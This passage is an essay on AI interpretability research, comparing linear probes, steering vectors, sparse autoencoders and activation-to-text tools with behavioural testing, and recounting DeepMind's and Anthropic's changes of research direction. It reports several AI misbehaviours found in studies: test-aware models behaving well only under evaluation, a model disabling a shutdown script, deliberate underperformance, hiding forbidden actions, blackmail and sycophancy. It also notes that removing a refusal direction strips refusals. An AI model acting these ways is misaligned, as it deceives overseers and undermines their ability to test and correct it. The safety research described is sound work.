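The oldest alternative is to test behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three ways the company does this. It gives models fixed sets of tasks that tend to bring out known kinds of misbehaviour, such as attacking computers outside the assigned task or hiding an obstacle from the user. It watches for misbehaviour during training and in ordinary use. It also has AI agents try to provoke misbehaviour. None of this requires knowledge of the model's internals, but a model may act differently if it recognises a test.

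OpenAI found that models which often reason about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though one would have expected them to behave better during tests. The models that did best in the tests still tended to do best in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

A probe needs access to the model's activations but very little understanding of them. Given a list of activations $h$, the usual linear probe calculates

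$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that some property is present. Training on labelled examples sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. This is a single weighted sum, so a developer can run it on everything a model reads or writes at almost no cost. But somebody has to decide what the probe should detect and collect examples of it.

Representation engineering also works with activations, and can change behaviour as well as detect it. In its simplest form, a researcher collects prompts that differ mainly in one respect, such as whether the speaker is honest, and subtracts one group's average activations from the other's:

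$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

The result, $v$, is a steering vector. Adding it to the model's activations pushes the model towards the property, and subtracting it (a negative $\alpha$) pushes the model away. Researchers have found a direction like this for refusal in chat models, and removing it often makes a model answer requests it would normally refuse. However, a steering vector doesn't explain how the model produces its outputs, and Makelov and colleagues' work on directions suggests that the vector could act through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

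The newest tools describe activations in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The verbaliser takes an activation from the model under study and produces a description of it. The reconstructor is trained to recover the original activation from the description alone. Omitting something important makes the reconstruction worse, so training favours informative descriptions. This tool detected Claude Opus 4.6's unspoken awareness of being tested.

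Unlike a probe, the verbaliser can find things nobody thought to look for. But training rewards the pair only for accurate reconstruction, not directly for descriptions that are true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions read sensibly and became more informative during training, for instance about a user's occupation when the model could infer it from context. The blog post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of a description, and that the verbaliser may invent the thoughts it is supposed to detect. That is a fair worry about a tool made from a language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings by other means, such as varying the prompt. This is a good answer for a handful of findings, but it would be hard to do for every alarm in continuous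 monitoring.

### Simple probes against dictionary features

Sparse autoencoders were for some years the main tool of the ambitious programme, so it matters whether they beat simpler methods at anything useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a direct comparison in March 2025. They reasoned that if an autoencoder had found the concepts a model uses, a probe that relied on just a few of the autoencoder's features should be less likely to pick up accidental cues in the training examples, and so should do better on unfamiliar data.

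The task was to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. The researchers used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and about 4,000 training prompts, which combined harmful requests from one public collection with ordinary instructions from another. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, for example by asking the model to play a character. They also made some alarming prompts harmless while keeping the alarming text, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The 3,850 test prompts came from other collections and had different disguises. Some asked the model to repeat an alarming text in capital letters, which a detector that relied on alarming words would wrongly flag.

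Plain probes on the model's activations were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 features fitted them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but was clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

When the researchers trained a plain probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of on the activations themselves, it also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts. This suggests that the autoencoder had lost some of the information the task needed. Another possible explanation is that the model has no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the plain probe may have succeeded by combining many weak clues. A probe restricted to 20 concepts would then do worse however good the concepts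 were, and the fault would lie in the idea that classifiers with fewer, clearer concepts generalise better.

The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing accidental differences in format between the two collections, such as prompts that ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before the comparison, which probably helped the plain probes, since they might otherwise have relied on them. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could detect such flaws about as well. Their autoencoder probes also did worse on average than plain ones in every setting they tried. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say that several promising results for autoencoders disappeared once they had searched hard for a good simple method as a comparison.

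This is good evidence that anyone who wants to detect a known property should start with a probe, but a change of data can still weaken one. In Huang and colleagues' price task, a new currency format badly weakened a probe but not the method based on the model's mechanism. The results may differ because Huang and colleagues already knew the right algorithm for the task, whereas Smith and colleagues relied on whatever features the autoencoder had learned.

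### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

After these results, Smith and colleagues made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team said it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and was now working directly on problems it expected to matter for the safety of very advanced AI.

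Part of the reason was that the team thought ambitious work, including its own, had progressed too slowly. It still saw no way to overcome several obstacles to near-complete reverse engineering, including superposition, self-repair and the error that autoencoders leave behind. Models had also begun to reason at length, use tools and act over many steps, which most existing techniques handle badly. They had begun to do things worth investigating too, such as recognising tests or gaming their rewards. The team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that very advanced AI arrives in two to five.

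The team now measures its progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models, chosen so that success would be real evidence of progress towards some goal for future models. For example, if the goal is to find hidden aims in powerful systems, one group of researchers can train an aim into a model and another can try to discover it. The team says it learned the need for such tasks after spending much of 2024 making autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, without knowing how accurate they needed to be or how useful any given improvement was.

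The team points out that proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that reacts only when a model openly thinks "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a poor test and still miss any model that lies competently.

The other half of the new approach is to try the simplest methods first, even if they don't involve the model's internals. In the team's example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems and learned partway through that it would be shut down before it could finish. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which of two conflicting instructions took priority, though its behaviour had looked like self-preservation. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation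 without examining its activations.

Google DeepMind continued to look inside models. It kept autoencoders as a way to discover things that nobody had thought to look for, and credits them with revealing that models represent whether they recognise a person or thing. It also describes ambitious reverse engineering as one reasonable bet among several, but wants people to judge it, like everything else, by whether it improves results on useful tasks.

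That standard may not be neutral, because an explanation of half a network might be worth little until someone completes it. If so, an ambitious programme would fail every test until shortly before it succeeded. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a related complaint that methods survive under this approach because they beat a simpler method on some measure, whether or not anyone understands more as a result. The team can reply that a proxy task may test understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving. A researcher in an ambitious programme who can't make any prediction of that kind after several years should probably be worried.

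### Problems found without looking inside

Well before these changes, Segerie (2023) made the comparative objection in its bluntest form in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, arguing that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability is probably better done without it. Segerie admits erring on the side of overstatement to give readers something definite to dispute.

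Much of the argument is that researchers often discover behaviours by other methods and use interpretability only afterwards to explain them. They noticed that networks can suddenly begin to generalise long after memorising their training data, and only then looked inside to find out why. They also discovered from ordinary measurements that models quickly acquire the ability to copy repeated sequences, and later used interpretability to link that ability to particular attention heads. Segerie thought that if DeepMind ever found deception in a language model, it would most likely do so by prompting.

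Segerie is also sceptical of the plan to list all of a model's features and check the list for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous model or to one that is good at recognising danger. People usually fear high-level abilities, such as hacking, and a simple test can show whether a model has them. There may also be no deceptive thought to find, since a model that has never had a chance to seize power may contain no plan to do so and still take the chance when it comes. Segerie quotes the researcher Evan Hubinger's comparison with a cleaning robot in a factory, which has no plan for what it would do in a jungle.

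Hubinger's point is the most serious of these, because it applies even to a perfect list of everything a model is currently computing. It also applies to behavioural tests, unless the testers can stage a convincing opportunity. An account of how the model chooses its actions might work better than either, since researchers could use it to predict what the model would do in the new situation, but nobody has such an account for a large model.

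Potts, who defends interpretability, gives perhaps the best example for the critics. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, mechanistic analysis did not help anyone foresee or fix the problem. Potts says that interpretability has not yet come close to its goal of making AI safer, and that most of the gains so far seem to have come from testing, adjustments to training and good software design.

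Sycophancy was a favourable case for behavioural methods, though, because a model that flatters everybody does so in front of millions of users. The Gemini case was also favourable, because the model wrote down its confusion. Neither case is much evidence that behavioural methods can find faults a model doesn't display, which are the faults that mainly concern defenders of interpretability.

### What looking inside has added

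Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides the clearest example. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly dropped to zero when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on this model before release. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical option to pass them. A team under Jack Lindsey subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Better test scenarios might eventually have shown the same thing, but it is hard to write scenarios that a capable model will believe are real.

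The 8 per cent figure needs some care, because a steering vector might make a model misbehave simply by disturbing its activations. Some vectors also stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone. So the researchers couldn't rely only on the vector with the most dramatic effect, and had to investigate further.

This success probably doesn't owe much to mechanistic explanation. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. Google DeepMind concludes that a very incomplete understanding was enough. The case supports working with a model's internals, but Kästner and Crook make a stronger claim.

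Audits for a planted objective are closer to a test of explanation. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model. Sparse autoencoders helped, but so did searches of the training data and clever prompting, so the experiment shows the value of access more clearly than the value of any one method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have since partly separated the effect of method from that of access. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the activation-to-text tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without the training data.

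Tests of this sort are also the right way to settle what neurons are useful for, because a component can be perfectly readable and still not help an auditor. This is one reason Shone and Dunlap turned to safety work in the second part of their study.

Defenders can also point out that one of the easiest alternatives, reading a model's written reasoning, is getting less reliable. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research studied two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, that often wrote that they suspected they were being tested. According to The Decoder, the models took more covert actions when the researchers removed these remarks from their reasoning, and fewer when the researchers added them. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 was much the same, but it changed activations instead of text. The text method works only as long as a model writes its suspicions down and acts on what it writes. One model in the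 study listed ten correct answers in its reasoning, then submitted only five and deliberately made two of them wrong.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which had done more than any other to promote the ambitious programme, announced that it had also changed course. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team had aimed to understand fully how neural networks work by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. This aim is close to Kästner and Crook's whole-system explanation. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards research that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

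Claude and other models have misbehaved in ways that matter outside the laboratory, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Somebody has to establish why, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted or which details of the situation influenced it. The team has put a good deal of effort into investigating such incidents and explaining them to the public, mostly because of this need.

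It also expects that reading a model's output will reveal less over time. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, developers will need monitors that read activations. Another purpose is to predict how training will shape later models. Lindsey notes that alignment training often generalises poorly, so an attempt to change Claude's character may change its behaviour only in narrow circumstances.

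The team's assessment of what is feasible supports the same conclusion. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is going well enough that Anthropic now monitors deployed models with systems based on such tools. Lindsey says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. This limit matters because Anthropic hopes to catch misbehaviour that the model's own words don't reveal, and there may be no other method to catch what the monitors miss.

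The team has kept part of its long-term aim. It still does basic research on how models think and how training generalises, and it has begun to describe the models' thinking at several levels of abstraction. But it no longer focuses mainly on pursuing that aim by reverse-engineering the whole network.

Critics of mechanistic interpretability can reasonably count this update in their favour, but it doesn't support Segerie's claim that people should do without interpretability altogether. Anthropic is putting more weight on reading activations because it expects behavioural methods to fail.

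### The case for continuing the ambitious programme

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse models, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in the same month as DeepMind's announcement. Gao compares the practical methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each attempt yields only a little information, which may mislead the programmer. A proper debugger shows everything at once, including mistaken assumptions the programmer didn't know they had made. Gao also worries about fixes that work for unknown reasons, because nobody can tell when they will stop working. A developer who knows why a safeguard works is more likely to notice that a new kind of model will break it.

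The steering vector for Sonnet 4.5 worked on that model, but nobody has a theory for predicting whether the same method will work on a model that represents tests differently. Developers can try it, which may be enough if they would notice a failure. Trying it is much less reassuring if a failed vector would produce the same result as a well-behaved model, with zero misbehavior in both cases.

Potts also responds to a different doubt, based on Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson". Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human insight. Some people infer that anything researchers learn from interpretability will soon be obsolete. Potts answers that insight can also help researchers find the simple method that scales. Early transformers marked each word's place in a text with a fixed label for each position.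 Researchers studied what the networks learned from these labels and found limits that more computing power alone would not have overcome. They then designed schemes that helped make today's very long inputs possible.

Potts rejects the claim that an engineering field can do without theory, answering that structural engineers need models of wind and epidemiologists need genetics. Potts's examples of success, though, mostly come from studying one component or one recurring pattern. They support analysis in general, but explaining a whole system is a much larger task than any of those studies.

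If responsible for judging whether a model was safe, Potts would rely mainly on a huge amount of adversarial testing by varied teams of people and AIs. Potts would also invest in interpretability for the long term, expecting behavioural tests to begin to fail as the stakes rise. This division of effort seems sensible, and it doesn't require believing that a complete explanation is within reach.

### How much the changes of course prove

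Two leading teams have tried the ambitious programme and moved most of their effort elsewhere. A sceptic commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* called this outcome entirely foreseeable. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead".

These are well-informed judgements by people who had every reason to hope for a different result, which makes them strong evidence that full explanations won't pay off soon. They are weaker evidence about whether such explanations are possible, because a team in a hurry would have made the same choice either way. Suppose someone starts with the probabilities in the second column below, and guesses how likely a team would be to change course in each case:

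| Whole-system explanation of large models is | Probability before | Chance that the team changes course | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible within about 3 years | 20% | 30% | 7.5% |
| Possible, but takes 15 years or more | 40% | 90% | 45% |
| Impossible in practice | 40% | 95% | 47.5% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. The announcement makes quick success look much less likely but barely changes how likely "slow" is relative to "impossible". A second announcement would add less evidence than the first, because the teams influence each other. DeepMind's essay uses Lindsey's work on Sonnet 4.5 as its leading example and discusses how that team chooses its projects.

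DeepMind changed direction nearly a year before Cammarata and others at Goodfire argued that neurons are readable, and Anthropic's shift had been under way for most of that year. So neither decision can have rested mainly on a judgment of those results.

Another commenter on DeepMind's essay objects to choosing research by its foreseeable payoff, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and would have been bad at choosing projects that had to pay off within ten years. Someone replies that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that the alternative may waste a great deal of time. Both are probably right about science in general. It doesn't follow that a company with a model to release next month should be the one to rely on research that may take many years to pay off. Universities and independent institutes don't face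 the same deadlines, though they have less access to the largest models.

### What the practical tools owe to the ambitious work

If the practical tools came out of the ambitious programme, abandoning it might keep researchers from developing better ones. The evidence that they did is mixed. Linear probes are older than most of the field, and anyone with access to activations can make a steering vector from two prompts without knowing anything about circuits. The idea that a network represents a concept as a direction was familiar from earlier research on word meanings, although the ambitious work did much to develop and test it.

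The activation-to-text tools draw little on dictionaries of features directly, since they consist of language models trained to reconstruct activations. Their stronger link to the ambitious programme is through people who worked on both. Subhash Kantamneni helped to lead both the study that found sparse autoencoders no better than simple methods and the one that introduced the new tool. DeepMind's team similarly says that the skills it learned from reverse engineering, such as designing careful interventions, carry over to other work. Researchers could presumably have learned those skills on other projects, but this team learned them through reverse engineering.

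Older tools are also still in use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls sparse autoencoders valuable and reports work on a version that averages over a whole turn of conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other interpretability techniques, among other methods, to confirm their verbaliser's findings about Claude Opus 4.6. A fluent description of a model's thoughts is easy to believe, so a developer who relies on one needs an independent way to find out when it is wrong.
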